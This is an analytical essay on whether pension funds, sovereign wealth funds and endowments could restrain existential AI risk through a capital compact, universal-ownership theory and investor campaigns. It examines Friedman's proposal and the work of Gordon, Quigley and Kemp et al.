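# Large Asset Owners as Governors of Existential Technology Risk When States Fail to Act

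## What large asset owners are and why they are asked to govern technology

Asset owners are institutions that hold capital for beneficiaries or for the public. They include pension funds, university and foundation endowments, and sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds (Norway built the largest from its oil revenue). Some writers now want these institutions to restrain technologies that could endanger humanity, especially artificial intelligence (AI), because they argue that governments cannot agree to do it. Alex Friedman, a former finance chief of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, makes the plainest version of this case in *How Many AI Regulators Has the Pope?* (2026). He proposes a compact of large asset owners that would make their capital conditional on safety oversight.

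Whether anything like that could work depends first on who owns shares, who votes them and how much money these institutions have.

### From a saver to a company

Take a nurse who pays part of her wages into a public pension fund each month. She has a claim to a pension. She does not own shares in any company, and she casts no vote at a company's annual meeting. Her say over how the fund invests is slight too. In some funds the members elect a few of the trustees. In a defined contribution plan, where the pension depends on what the saver's own account has earned, she can often choose among a handful of investment options. (A defined benefit plan promises her a set pension instead, and leaves the fund or the employer to make up any shortfall.)

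A pension fund is an asset owner. Its trustees owe its members a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act prudently and in the beneficiaries' interest, but they have discretion within that duty. If the fund buys shares itself, it holds the voting rights. If it hires an asset manager, a firm such as BlackRock that invests other people's money, it can specify in the contract what the manager may buy, how the manager must vote and what the manager must report.

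Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund (GPIF) tried paying fund managers to use shareholder votes well. Many managers run index funds, which hold whatever shares are on a published list. They have little reason to spend money on talking to companies, because each manager gains so little from it. The OECD survey *Institutional Investor Engagement and Stewardship* reports that GPIF gave several index managers an extra mandate and a fee structure for this work. Some environmental, social and governance scores of Japanese companies then improved, though that is weak evidence of better conduct. The arrangement still shows that an owner can set terms for its managers and pay them to meet those terms.

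A pension fund has less say over voting when it buys units in a pooled fund alongside other clients instead of having its own account with the manager. The pooled fund is then the legal shareholder, and the manager normally votes all its shares, though some large managers now let clients choose among voting policies. The pension fund can bargain, complain or take its money elsewhere. According to the OECD, managers held 65% of listed equity (shares that trade on an exchange) in the United States and 59% in the United Kingdom in 2024, while asset owners held 10% or more in only a handful of markets. Giné (2025), in *How Institutional Investors Have Changed Governance Mechanisms Around The World*, reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street rank among the top five shareholders in 90% of the companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large US firms.

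The company is at the end of the chain. Shareholders elect its board and vote on proposals, but executives run the business and don't need shareholders' permission to train or release an AI model. The nurse's money may never reach the company, because when a manager buys a share on the exchange, the payment goes to whoever sold it. The company receives new capital only when it issues new shares or borrows.

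### What diversification leaves behind

An asset owner that dislikes what a company does can keep its shares and try to influence the company, or sell them. The first approach, stewardship, uses votes, meetings with management and public statements. In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1, with less than 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the oil company's board because large index funds and pension funds backed its candidates. The second approach is divestment, as when a university endowment sells its coal shares and refuses to buy more. CalPERS, the Californian fund that is the largest public pension plan in the United States, favours stewardship, at least on climate. Pension Policy International's *US. State And Local Pensions Must Confront AI's Systemic Risks* quotes the fund's view that responsibility for decarbonisation "should not be passed off to others by a passive divestment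 effort".

That preference makes more sense for a universal owner, meaning an asset owner so widely diversified that its returns depend more on the whole economy than on any one company. Norway's fund, which has meaningful stakes in about 70 markets outside Norway, is the obvious example. If one of its companies damages the rest of the economy, selling that company's shares does not protect the fund from the damage.

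A textbook formula makes the point more exactly. Suppose a fund splits its money equally among *n* shares, each with the same variance σ² (a measure of how widely its returns swing), and suppose that any two of them have the correlation ρ. The variance of the whole portfolio is then

σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²

The first term covers risks specific to single companies, such as a failed drug or accounting fraud, and it shrinks towards zero as the fund buys shares in more companies. The second term approaches ρσ². If each company's shares have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 30% and the correlation is 0.25, a fund holding one company has a standard deviation of 30%, and a fund holding either a hundred or ten thousand companies has one of about 15%.

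Diversification does not remove systemic risk, which hits most assets at once, as in the financial crisis of 2008. The article that quotes CalPERS argues that systemic factors determine the vast majority of pension returns, so trustees must look beyond each company's profitability. However, the article is about the electricity demand and emissions of AI data centres, not extinction risk.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity would not recover. An engineered pandemic that killed nearly everyone would be an example. No portfolio can protect investors from that, so in a sense it is the purest systemic risk. The formula is little help with it because investors estimate σ and ρ from past prices, and no price history includes a human extinction.

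### Why rival states and firms may not hold back

Suppose an AI company can earn $2 billion by releasing a model six months early without a full safety test, but doing so adds an expected loss of $10 billion that falls on the whole world. The company has a reason to release because it bears only a small part of that loss. Its competitor faces the same choice, and each knows that if it alone waits, it loses the market while most of the danger remains. Rival states are in a similar position, since each gains a military or economic advantage by moving first and all of them bear the danger. People inside the industry concede part of this. Wagman (2026), in *Pope and Anthropic Agree*, quotes Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, on the "incentives and constraints that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". An essay that Just Security published when the European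 Union's AI Act was still a draft described the same problem among governments, most of which feared that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere. The essay concluded that the more leverage a party has over AI, the less interest it has in regulating it. Governments have since made some rules for AI, but a rule in one jurisdiction does not end the race with another.

The appeal of the universal owner is that its sums come out differently. A fund that owns 1% of everything holds both companies in the example. If one takes $2 billion from the other, the fund is no better off, yet it bears $100 million of the $10 billion loss. It therefore has a reason to want both to wait. (This assumes that the early release only moves profits from one company to another. If haste also creates new profits, the fund gets a share of those too, and the answer is no longer obvious.)

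Acting on such an interest would be a form of private governance, in which non-state bodies make and enforce rules, as people usually expect governments to do. Friedman's examples include the Carbon Disclosure Project, which began when a coalition of investors wanted comparable climate data and became a reporting standard for thousands of companies.

### How much capital asset owners hold

Friedman writes that sovereign wealth funds, public pension systems and large endowments manage more than $75 trillion, "or around 70% of world GDP", and that they "own a majority share of the world economy". The first claim needs a lot of explanation, and the second looks wrong.

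Published totals vary widely because compilers differ in what they include. The Thinking Ahead Institute's *Global Pension Assets Study 2026* (2026) covers all pension savings, private and public, in 22 markets. The institute's *Norway's SWF topples Japan to become world's largest asset owner* (2025) ranks the hundred largest asset owners. The data firm Global SWF tracks state-owned investors, among which it counts central banks, and gives totals in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) and *2026 GSR Scoreboard* (2026). The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, has a figure for sovereign funds and public pension funds alone.

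| What the total covers | Date | Amount | Compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension savings in 22 markets, public and private | End of 2025 | $68.3 trillion | Thinking Ahead Institute |
| State-owned investors, including central banks | Mid-2026 | $62.5 trillion | Global SWF |
| Sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds | About 2023 | $36 trillion | CFA Institute |
| The 100 largest asset owners | End of 2024 | $29.3 trillion | Thinking Ahead Institute |
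| Sovereign wealth funds alone | Start of 2026 | Over $15 trillion | Global SWF |

The $75 trillion roughly matches the sources linked in Friedman's article, which are the pension study of 2025 and work on sovereign funds by the asset manager State Street. AXA IM reports that the pension study put the total at $58.5 trillion at the end of 2024. In *Investment trends among sovereign wealth funds*, State Street's Gorshkov and Hentov (2026) count $12.2 trillion in 33 funds and estimate that this is 85% of all sovereign fund assets, which implies a total of about $14.4 trillion. Together, pension and sovereign funds would hold about $73 trillion, before counting endowments.

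Friedman's figure is about right as a total for pension and sovereign money, but it covers more than public pension systems, because the pension study includes private employers' schemes and individual retirement savings. In the seven largest markets, 63% of pension assets are in defined contribution plans, and in many of those the saver picks the investments, so no central board could commit the money to a compact. The CFA Institute's $36 trillion, about half Friedman's figure, is closer to what he describes. The money is also less international than the term "global compact" implies, since the United States accounts for 66% of pension assets in the 22 markets.

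The comparison with GDP is a separate problem because it divides a stock (assets held on a given day) by a flow (the value of what the world produces in a year). Friedman's percentage means that these institutions hold assets worth about eight months of world output, not that they own that percentage of the world's assets. Calculating their share would require dividing their assets by total assets.

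The Financial Stability Board's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) puts total global financial assets at $503.7 trillion at the end of 2024. The owners' $75 trillion is about 15% of that. This probably understates their share, because the Board adds up the balance sheets of financial institutions that own claims on one another. If a pension fund puts $100 into an investment fund and the investment fund buys shares with it, the total rises by $200. State Street Global Advisors' *Investment Trends Among Sovereign Wealth Funds*, an earlier edition of the sovereign fund paper, uses a narrower measure. It valued all the assets open to institutional investors at $165 trillion in the first half of 2023. On that basis the share would be 45%, which is too high, since markets rose between that date and the counts behind the $75 trillion. The true share is presumably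 between the two figures, and so less than half, even with every private retirement account included.

Large asset owners also hold only a minority of company shares, the assets that carry votes. The OECD's *Corporate Governance Factbook* (2025) values the world's listed companies at $125 trillion. Pension savings in the 22 markets stood at $62.3 trillion at the end of 2024, and in the seven largest markets an average of 48% was in equities. If that proportion held everywhere, pension savers would own about $30 trillion of shares, or 24% of the total. Gorshkov and Hentov put sovereign funds' share at about 6%, which brings the combined figure to about 30%. This estimate is rough, but the error would have to be very large for the true figure to be a majority. Institutional investors of every kind, including asset managers, own nearly half of all listed equity, according to the OECD. Listed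 companies are themselves only part of the economy, which also includes family firms, homes, farmland and state property.

This weakens the argument from power but not the argument from motive. A fund needs a broad portfolio to suffer from a worldwide calamity, and 1% of everything is broad enough. But if large owners hold 15% of financial assets, or even 45%, a company can still turn to plenty of other investors, and the owners who could realistically sign an agreement hold less than that.

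Their position is somewhat stronger in private markets, where investors buy stakes in unlisted companies, buildings and infrastructure. Gorshkov and Hentov estimate that sovereign funds hold up to 14% of the investable private market, more than twice their share of listed equity. A fund that puts new money directly into an unlisted company can also negotiate terms with it. Many funds are already making such deals in AI. Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI* reports a boom in this spending, and Gorshkov and Hentov name data centres and AI among the reasons private holdings rose from 25% of sovereign portfolios at the end of 2020 to 29% five years later. The funds best placed to set conditions on AI are therefore also among the investors paying for its expansion.

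## The case for asset owners acting where states cannot

Friedman would have funds use that spending as leverage, since they can refuse to finance an AI company unless it accepts oversight. He thinks large funds have a financial reason to do this that governments and AI companies lack. His article responds to Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which warned that AI without guardrails could subjugate humankind. Friedman finds the warning morally powerful but doubts that either the Catholic Church or governments will set the world's technology agenda.

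### Friedman's argument in steps

Project Syndicate, which supplies opinion articles to newspapers, published the piece on 26 May 2026. It is short, and Friedman leaves some steps implicit. With those filled in, the argument is:

1. AI crosses borders, so governments could control its dangers only by agreeing on common rules.
2. Governments will not agree soon. The United States is abandoning global leadership and competes with China to dominate the leading technologies, India wants strategic autonomy, and most developing countries care more about growth than constraint. A state may even find it rational to accelerate at any cost if that shifts the balance of power, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb.
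3. AI companies will not restrain themselves, because extra risk can be rational for a company that gains an advantage over its competitors.
4. Large asset owners lose from a calamitous failure anywhere, because they own part of almost everything. Their duty to earn long-term returns therefore gives them a reason to prevent one.
5. Their capital crosses borders, and AI companies need enough of it to accept conditions in return.
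6. Enough large asset owners can agree on the same conditions.

Conclusion: large asset owners should agree to make their capital conditional on oversight standards for AI.

A pension trustee who cares only about paying pensions in 2060 has a reason to want safe AI, so the argument doesn't depend on altruism. She can also act without waiting for the US and Chinese governments. Friedman says much less about whether owners could agree and whether companies would then comply, and on those questions he relies on precedent, chiefly the Sullivan Principles for US companies in apartheid South Africa and the Carbon Disclosure Project.

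He also overstates his conclusion. He calls diversified owners "the only entities capable of imposing needed constraints at scale", but his argument does not rule out courts, insurers or a single government regulating the companies on its own territory. Asset owners can still have good reason to act even if others could too. If a treaty is ten years off and asset owners could lower the risk somewhat in the meantime, they have a reason to start now. They also don't need to own most of the world economy, so long as AI companies would find their money hard to replace.

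### What a diversified owner stands to lose

A made-up example shows how far the interests of a company's shareholders can diverge from those of a universal owner. Suppose an AI developer is worth $1 trillion and all the world's assets are worth $200 trillion. The developer can raise its own value by 20% by taking a step, such as releasing a model without a full test, that adds a 1% chance of destroying all those assets.

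| | The developer's own shareholders | Owners of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what they hold | $1 trillion | $200 trillion |
| Gain from the step | $0.2 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
| Expected loss (1% of holdings) | About $0.01 trillion | About $2 trillion |
| Net result | Gain of about $0.19 trillion | Loss of about $1.8 trillion |

People who own everything, including the developer, receive the same gain as people who own only the developer, but they have more to lose. People whose only asset is the developer can lose no more than that asset, however much damage the developer does elsewhere.

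The same arithmetic gives the largest risk that each group would accept. A group has holdings worth *V*, and the step offers it a gain of *G* but adds a chance *p* of ruin. The step raises the group's expected wealth when (1 − *p*)(*V* + *G*) is greater than *V*, or when *p* is less than *G*/(*V* + *G*). The limit is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%, for the developer's own shareholders and 0.2/200.2, or about 0.1%, for the owners of everything. At any risk between those two figures, a developer that faithfully serves its own shareholders will take a step that a universal owner would pay to prevent.

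The size of the fund makes no difference, since a fund that owns 1% of everything has 1% of the gain and 1% of the loss. What matters is how much of its portfolio is in the developer, and here that is only 0.5%. A fund with a tenth of its money in the developer would come out ahead, because a 2% gain on the whole portfolio outweighs a 1% chance of losing it. So the example supports Friedman for very diversified owners, and more weakly as their portfolios fill up with AI companies. (It counts only money, and it gives the developer's shareholders no credit for wanting to stay alive.)

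### Thirty years of universal ownership

This reasoning predates Friedman's argument and was first applied to less serious problems than extinction. Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, dates the term "universal owner" to the 1990s and quotes a 1996 book by Robert Monks and Nell Minow. They observed that a pension fund can concern itself with vocational education, pollution and retraining, while the owner of a single company or industry would reject such costs because they make that company or industry less competitive.

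James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed the idea into a theory. Early in the twentieth century, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had identified the separation of ownership from control as the main problem of the American corporation. Hawley and Williams argued in *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism* (1997) that since the 1970s ownership had been becoming concentrated again in pension funds and mutual funds, which by the 1990s held more than half the shares of the 1,000 largest US corporations. In their book *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), they concluded that institutions with a stake in such a broad range of companies have to consider how one company's actions affect the rest of the portfolio.

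Hawley (2011), in *Towards a Fiduciary Capitalism Perspective on Business Ethics*, counts some sovereign wealth funds as universal owners, including those of Norway and Australia. He notes that they have no fiduciary obligations as such, though their legal mandates and practices are much like those of funds that do. Friedman does not mention this difference when he attributes a fiduciary obligation to sovereign funds, pension systems and endowments alike. A sovereign fund's duty to protect long-term returns depends on the mandate its government gave it, which the government can change.

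Madison Condon, a law professor, put numbers on the theory for climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020). In her example, which Gordon summarises, shareholders force ExxonMobil to cut production drastically. The company accounts for about 1% of global carbon emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel. Condon uses an economic model by William Nordhaus that connects emissions to world output, and finds that a diversified investor would benefit from the cut even if ExxonMobil's market value fell sharply. As in the AI example, gains on the investor's other holdings would outweigh a large loss on one.

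Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock object that other producers, including state-owned oil companies, may simply pump the oil that ExxonMobil does not. AI has the same problem, since one developer's restraint achieves little while its competitors carry on. Friedman would presumably answer that the compact covers every company that wants its members' money, so no competitor gains by refusing its terms. That works for competitors that need the money, but not for a developer backed by a government or a rich parent company, which is in the same position as a state-owned oil producer.

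Gordon, who teaches law at Columbia, asks a more practical question about what a diversified fund should do with its votes. He doubts it should spend much effort making individual companies more profitable. If Burger King runs its restaurants better, it will probably take customers from McDonald's, and an index fund owns both. He thinks such funds should concentrate on systematic risk, which is the risk that remains after diversification (the ρσ² of the variance formula). He names climate change and financial instability as sources of it and, more tentatively, social instability.

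Gordon's banking example is the closest to AI. In it, activist investors want a large bank to take more risk to raise its returns. The bank's other shareholders might profit, but Gordon says an index fund should weigh the danger to its whole portfolio and may do better to side with the cautious management, because the failure of one such bank can cause widespread losses, as the failure of Lehman Brothers did. He points out that no single oil company can set off a climate shock in this way. If one AI model could cause a catastrophe, its developer would resemble the bank more than the oil company, and making even one developer safer would remove a danger, whatever its competitors did. On this point the theory fits AI better than climate, although most recent work has developed it for climate.

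Gordon also answers the objection that a shareholder should not sacrifice one company's value for the sake of others. Large investors already vote by general rules. For instance, they oppose classified boards, in which only some of the directors face election each year. Some companies would probably do better with such a board, but the investors expect a uniform rule to raise returns on average. In a reply to Kahan and Rock, also titled *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon (2023) repeats that law and practice have already moved beyond a focus on the single company, but concedes that present institutions and politics limit how deeply asset managers can engage with such risks.

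His remedies are therefore modest. He wants fund managers to support disclosure rules, publish principles and vote on proposals that other shareholders bring, since index funds charge too little to pay for much else. He calls this stance "rational reticence". Making capital conditional on safety audits goes much further than this.

Gordon is openly suspicious of universal owners as a way around politics, and accuses the visionary version of the idea of a "four-way sleight of hand". He objects that savers have interests apart from their portfolios, that funds need not take account of costs that fall on people who own no shares, that much of the economy is privately held and outside the universal portfolio, and that governments will never surrender power to asset managers. The first two objections lose their force when the risk is extinction, since savers and non-shareholders would both like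 to survive and the fund's interest coincides with theirs, but the objections about private companies and governments still apply.

Luca Enriques and Alessandro Romano propose that corporate law give shareholders who maximise the value of a whole portfolio more influence over the most central firms. They aim to reduce the risk of catastrophic externalities (harms to outsiders) such as climate change or financial crises. They illustrate the proposal with the rules on disclosing who owns a company's shares. A country could adopt such a law without a treaty, but its government would still have to be willing to act.

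### Quigley's turn towards catastrophe

Ellen Quigley, who advises the chief financial officer of the University of Cambridge on responsible investment, has brought the theory closest to existential risk. *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* (Quigley, 2019) adds what she calls a catastrophic risk lens, which means paying attention to events in the fat tail of a probability distribution. A fund that plans around average outcomes will miss these events, which are rare, but less rare than a bell curve implies, and can do enough damage to outweigh everything more likely.

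She also distinguishes universal owners from what she calls "universal managers", the large, mostly passive asset managers that people often confuse with them. The managers hold the same broad range of companies, but she argues that their incentives discourage them from addressing climate change and other catastrophic risks. Owners therefore finance conduct that harms their own long-term interests. If she is right, a compact that relied on asset managers' goodwill would fail, and Friedman has good reason to impose its requirements on them by contract.

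Quigley's later paper, *Universal Ownership in Practice* (2020), discusses what owners should do. It names climate change, inequality and pandemics as risks that owners cannot diversify away and can reduce only by changing the real economy. Because trading existing shares brings a company no new money, Quigley wants owners to focus on new capital and on forceful stewardship of the shares they already hold. She also wants metrics that companies cannot game and engagement with public policy. Her inclusion of policy suggests that even a committed believer in universal ownership does not expect capital alone to reduce these risks.

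Whether enough owners would act together depends partly on norms. In *Universal Ownership and the Polycrisis*, Quigley (2023) argues that universal ownership could become self-reinforcing, because as more funds behave like universal owners, others come to regard the behaviour as normal and copy it. She proposes four experiments for asset owners to test this. One would give companies advance notice of future litigation, so that markets price the cost of later harms now. She finds that the theory has the potential to become such a norm, but does not show that it will.

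Until recently, the field of AI governance paid little attention to investors. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore organised six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries, alongside 60 interviews, which it describes in *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026). Most of those who attended the roundtables came from stewardship teams concerned with listed shares. A month later, Friedman proposed something much more demanding than stewardship.

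### How the compact would work

The founding group would consist of sovereign funds, public pension funds and foundation endowments. Friedman admits that these institutions differ politically, but he thinks they have enough in common because their liabilities stretch over decades, they are exposed to the whole system, and they have already begun to consider more than the highest return in their governance frameworks.

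The members first agree on a core set of metrics. Friedman's two examples are independent safety audits and human oversight of AI systems involved in critical decisions. The nurse's fund then requires every asset manager that invests its money to report on these metrics. This could extend the compact's reach well beyond its members' own holdings. A manager that has collected safety data on a company for one client has it for all its clients, and may find it simpler to ask every company the same questions.

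Next, the fund combines the reports for its whole portfolio and sends the result to an independent non-profit that the members have set up. Friedman models this non-profit on a data pool that US insurers created in 1971. It removes the names, aggregates the submissions and publishes benchmarks. The nurse's fund might learn, to use invented figures, that 40% of its money in AI companies is in companies with an independent safety audit, compared with 55% for the typical member. The fund must publish its own result and show how its exposure has changed over time. Above certain thresholds, an independent party must verify what the fund discloses.

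The compact's earlier steps gather a great deal of information but only require AI companies to answer questions. The final step requires companies in high-risk domains to undergo independent safety audits and demonstrate that they follow established risk-management protocols. Members withhold capital from companies that do not.

Friedman's outline leaves open where the thresholds lie, who qualifies as an auditor, which protocols count as established, and what happens to a member that keeps investing in a company that has failed an audit. "Capital access" is also ambiguous. In a private deal, the fund can write the audit into the terms, but if it already holds shares in a listed company, it is unclear whether it must sell them or only stop buying more. The condition would have the most effect on new shares, new loans and private deals, given Quigley's point about where money reaches a company.

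The benchmarks will put little pressure on universal owners over their listed holdings, because these owners hold nearly the same companies and will therefore get nearly the same scores. Comparing their private holdings would reveal more, since one fund may have put billions into an AI developer and another nothing.

Funds are also tempted to stay out of the compact, because if it makes AI safer, a fund that never joined is safer too and can buy the stakes that members have to turn down. In the worked example, a fund that owns 1% of everything and refuses to finance the dangerous step gives up its share of the gain, and it still faces the same risk if another investor steps in. The funds would then be in a race much like the one between AI companies. Publishing each member's results gives members a reason to keep their word but does not affect funds outside the compact. Friedman therefore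 asks for a critical mass of owners, and the whole proposal depends on whether one can form.

### How Friedman distinguishes it from ESG

Friedman has professional experience with this kind of reporting as co-founder and co-chief executive of Novata, which sells software and services that private-market investors use to collect, benchmark and report sustainability data. A compact that made every asset manager report on AI would probably enlarge the market for such products. He therefore has a commercial interest in the reporting half of the compact, though this is not an objection to the compact's design.

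He credits ESG investing, which takes environmental, social and governance factors into account, with the insight that investment decisions have effects on outsiders and that companies have a financial interest in managing them. His complaint is that it pursued too many objectives, with metrics that were poorly standardised and often beside the point, and that it looked like advocacy of particular values in fiduciary language. Critics called it "woke" capitalism. The compact would deal with one category of risk and one agreed set of metrics. Friedman contrasts it with the Net Zero Asset Owner Alliance and the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, climate coalitions that he calls failures and whose pledges, he says, appeared to come at the expense of returns. (He adds that the compact carries no antitrust risk.)

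A 2026 opinion article in Institutional Investor similarly calls on asset owners to examine the risk of losing control of AI separately from bias and privacy. The article describes this as recognizing capital that is already at risk, rather than adopting an ideology or stretching ESG into speculative territory.

The compact is narrower than ESG, but its reasoning is less distinctive than Friedman suggests, because Gordon defends climate engagement on the same ground, as a way to reduce a risk that no investor can diversify away. Someone who doesn't accept that argument about carbon has no obvious reason to accept it about AI. The compact would also cost its members money on some holdings. In the worked example, the fund wants the developer to forgo a 20% gain, and a critic who looks only at that holding will see a pension fund throwing away returns.

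Quigley criticizes ESG for a different reason, which applies to part of Friedman's own plan. She objects that ESG frameworks focus on the dangers the world poses to a portfolio, when a universal owner should care about what its investments do to the world. Friedman wants members to measure their "exposure" to AI and compare it with their peers'. Measuring exposure makes sense for coal prices, because a fund can escape them by selling coal shares, but a fund cannot escape extinction by selling shares. He also calls the risk "quantifiable", but his proposed metrics would record whether a company had an audit or kept a human in charge, not the probability of a catastrophe. They would be useful to the extent that auditors know which precautions lower that probability and companies have to adopt them.

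## The case for investor pressure as a route to public rules

Some writers think investors do most good by helping to bring about laws that require companies to take precautions. Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024) make this case in *Financing Our Final Hour* for a range of catastrophic risks, from nuclear war to advanced AI. They want institutional investors to put pressure on the companies responsible, but they don't expect this to cut off the companies' funding. Quigley is one of the chapter's five authors, and the work behind it contributed to the University of Cambridge's decision to sell its fossil fuel investments.

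### Stigma and law rather than share prices

Kemp and colleagues accept that selling existing shares takes no money from the company. They judge that campaigns against tobacco, gambling and arms have done those industries negligible financial harm. By 2022, 1,508 institutions with combined assets of $40.43 trillion had pledged to divest from fossil fuels in some form, but Kemp and colleagues think this has also done comparatively little financial damage.

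Supporters of divestment hope it will gradually damage a company's reputation. A university announces that it is selling its shares because the company's business is wrong, other institutions follow, and being associated with the company becomes embarrassing. The company then finds it harder to recruit and has fewer allies when a legislature considers taxing or banning what it does. Supporters cite Dow Chemical, whose $5 million contract to make napalm for the Vietnam War probably cost it billions of dollars through boycotts and recruiting trouble.

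The evidence that such campaigns lead to legislation is weaker. Kemp and colleagues credit them with helping to bring about the tobacco taxes and advertising rules that many countries now have, and with close involvement in the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. Their contribution to the tobacco rules is hard to measure because doctors were pressing governments at the same time. With nuclear weapons, the law also influenced investors, since the 2017 treaty banning the weapons helped campaigners persuade funds to exclude their makers. Bergman's study of fossil fuel divestment, which Kemp and colleagues cite, found small direct effects and significant indirect ones, such as a change in public debate, but such a change still falls short of legislation.

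### Why an investor would take part

The chapter gives investors six reasons to act. Four come from existing campaigns:

- It is wrong to support or profit from serious harm.
- The law already obliges some investors to consider such risks, and may oblige more.
- Portfolios that leave out harmful companies may earn as much as others.
- Whoever sells early escapes the losses when regulation or lawsuits arrive.

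The paper adds two arguments of its own. Universities, churches and other institutions meant to last forever have to guard against whatever would end them, and universal owners, whose investments span the whole economy, suffer from damage to any part of it.

The financial reasons are the weakest when the danger is extinction. One study cited in the chapter found that portfolios with and without fossil fuel shares performed similarly from 1927 to 2016, but a trustee cannot infer from this what leaving out AI companies would cost. Investors who kept their tobacco shares may also have done better than those who sold. Selling early protects a fund from a new law but not from a catastrophe, so it makes sense only to an investor who expects the law. An investor who agrees with Friedman that governments are deadlocked has little reason to expect one.

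Kemp and colleagues point out that employees in Germany, Sweden and several other European states have a legal right to take part in managing their companies. They suggest that workers could one day use this right against dangerous projects, but concede that this has not happened yet.

The moral argument and the argument from permanence apply to any catastrophe. But an institution can believe it is permanent and still finance the danger. Norway's fund, for example, exists to safeguard wealth for future generations, yet most of the money flowing into it comes from oil and gas. According to the paper, campaigners have rarely used the two new arguments in public, so nobody knows yet whether they persuade trustees.

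### Six tactics and when to escalate

Kemp and colleagues arrange the tactics open to investors from the least to the most confrontational. ("Acquest" is their word for a takeover.)

| Tactic | What the investor does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | Votes its shares and files resolutions | The company can change, and the investor has a sizeable voting stake |
| Protest | Criticises the company at annual meetings, lobbies executives or sues | The company can change; one share may be enough |
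| Request | Asks governments for rules | The industry is politically weak, or investors are strong enough to overcome it |
| Divest | Sells, reduces or freezes its holdings | The company cannot or will not change |
| Reinvest | Puts money into safer alternatives | As for divestment, or as standard practice |
| Acquest | Buys the company, or part of it, to reform or close it | Other tactics have failed and the investor can afford it |

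The direct route to public rules is to ask governments for them, the tactic called "request". At the 2018 Katowice climate summit, 420 investors managing over $32 trillion asked governments for stringent emissions policies and better financial reporting on climate. The other tactics can prepare for such a request, because politicians find it easier to regulate a company that the public has stopped defending. On this view, an AI company's influence over politicians matters as much as its need for capital, and a rich company may have plenty of influence even when it needs little capital.

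The paper draws on interviews with 11 people involved in campaigns to identify four considerations for when investors should escalate: whether the company can change, whether it is willing to, how long the pressure has gone on, and how susceptible the company is to activism. Arms makers, for instance, could survive without nuclear contracts, but most large oil companies could not survive without oil. The paper's test of willingness is where a company directs its new capital spending, research budget and acquisitions. On that test, an AI developer's published principles would count for little compared with the share of its researchers and computing power assigned to safety.

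Their timetable is too slow for AI. They would use only votes and meetings if these could change a company within a reasonable period, such as five to ten years depending on the urgency, and they cite an investment firm that warned companies two years before selling its holdings in them. That pace may suit an oil company planning a field that will produce for decades. But a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) can release several generations of models in five years, so investors would have to escalate much sooner and with less evidence about what was working.

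### Which risks suit an investor campaign

According to Kemp and colleagues, campaigns work best with a villain who knowingly adds to the danger, a hero (a safer company or practice to support), good organisation, and investors with leverage. They cite an online experiment with 1,500 Americans in which a compelling hero shaped views on climate policy more than any other part of the story. But the campaign against nuclear weapons makers has persuaded large funds without a profitable hero. The four conditions are therefore better read as advantages than as requirements, and Kemp and colleagues drew them from a small number of well-known campaigns.

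They then rate six risks. Only the first two, included for comparison, already have investor campaigns. The table gives the ratings on the other three conditions.

| Risk | Investor leverage | Villain | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | High | High | High |
| Nuclear war | Medium | High | Low |
| Biotechnology | Medium | Mixed | Yes |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | High | Yes | No |
| Advanced AI systems | Medium | Mixed | Mixed |
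| Asteroids and other natural risks | Low | Low | Low to medium |

These are judgements, and the paper is undecided about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. It concludes that both villain and hero are "mixed". It rates leverage over these weapons as high because a few investors hold so much of the defence industry, and calculates that five institutions own 41% of Lockheed Martin. But those five include the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, and Quigley has doubted in earlier work that asset managers have the incentive to use such power against catastrophic risks.

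In biotechnology, states, terrorists and well-meaning academics create much of the danger, and shareholders have no influence over them. Shareholders have more influence over companies that make DNA to order. Members of an industry group with about 80% of the world's commercial capacity already screen both sequences and customers, so investors could press the remaining companies to do the same. No company causes the risk from asteroids, so investors have none to press, although a fund could pay for detection.

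Advanced AI gets its middling marks because the villain and the hero may be the same company. Google DeepMind and OpenAI develop the most capable systems and also do much of the safety research. In 2019 OpenAI held back a language model for fear of misuse, and the authors wonder why it was building something so reckless in the first place. They expect a campaign to become easier as responsible and irresponsible developers grow easier to tell apart. (They also write that no campaign had yet proposed redirecting investment to prevent dangerous AI, which was true before Friedman's article.)

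For technologies with both good and harmful uses, they recommend a seventh tactic, engagement, before any confrontation. Investors would first study the technology and draw up two watchlists, one of companies that might develop harmful versions and one of customers likely to misuse them. They would then negotiate guidelines with the companies. A company might agree to disclose its contracts in sensitive areas, refuse to work with certain customers and hold board sessions on misuse. Companies that followed the guidelines would count as safe investments, and the rest would face the other tactics in turn. The Dutch peace organisation PAX does something similar for autonomous weapons, grading companies from "best practice" to "high concern".

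This would work well against a surveillance contractor, where the danger comes from the customer. It would do less about a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands, or that its developer cannot control, because a list of customers would not reveal the problem. Investors would need the guidelines to cover how the company trains and tests its models, which would mean returning to Friedman's safety audits. Both plans also have the weakness that a company that helps write the guidelines can hold out for weak ones.

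### Buying time while governments are deadlocked

Investor pressure could also do some of a government's work until the government acts. Vandenbergh and Gilligan, in *Beyond Politics* (2017), argue that private action on climate change can buy time while governments move slowly or resist. Farber's review, *Going Private* (2018), notes that they regard a strong international agreement as the ideal, but they don't want people to wait for it.

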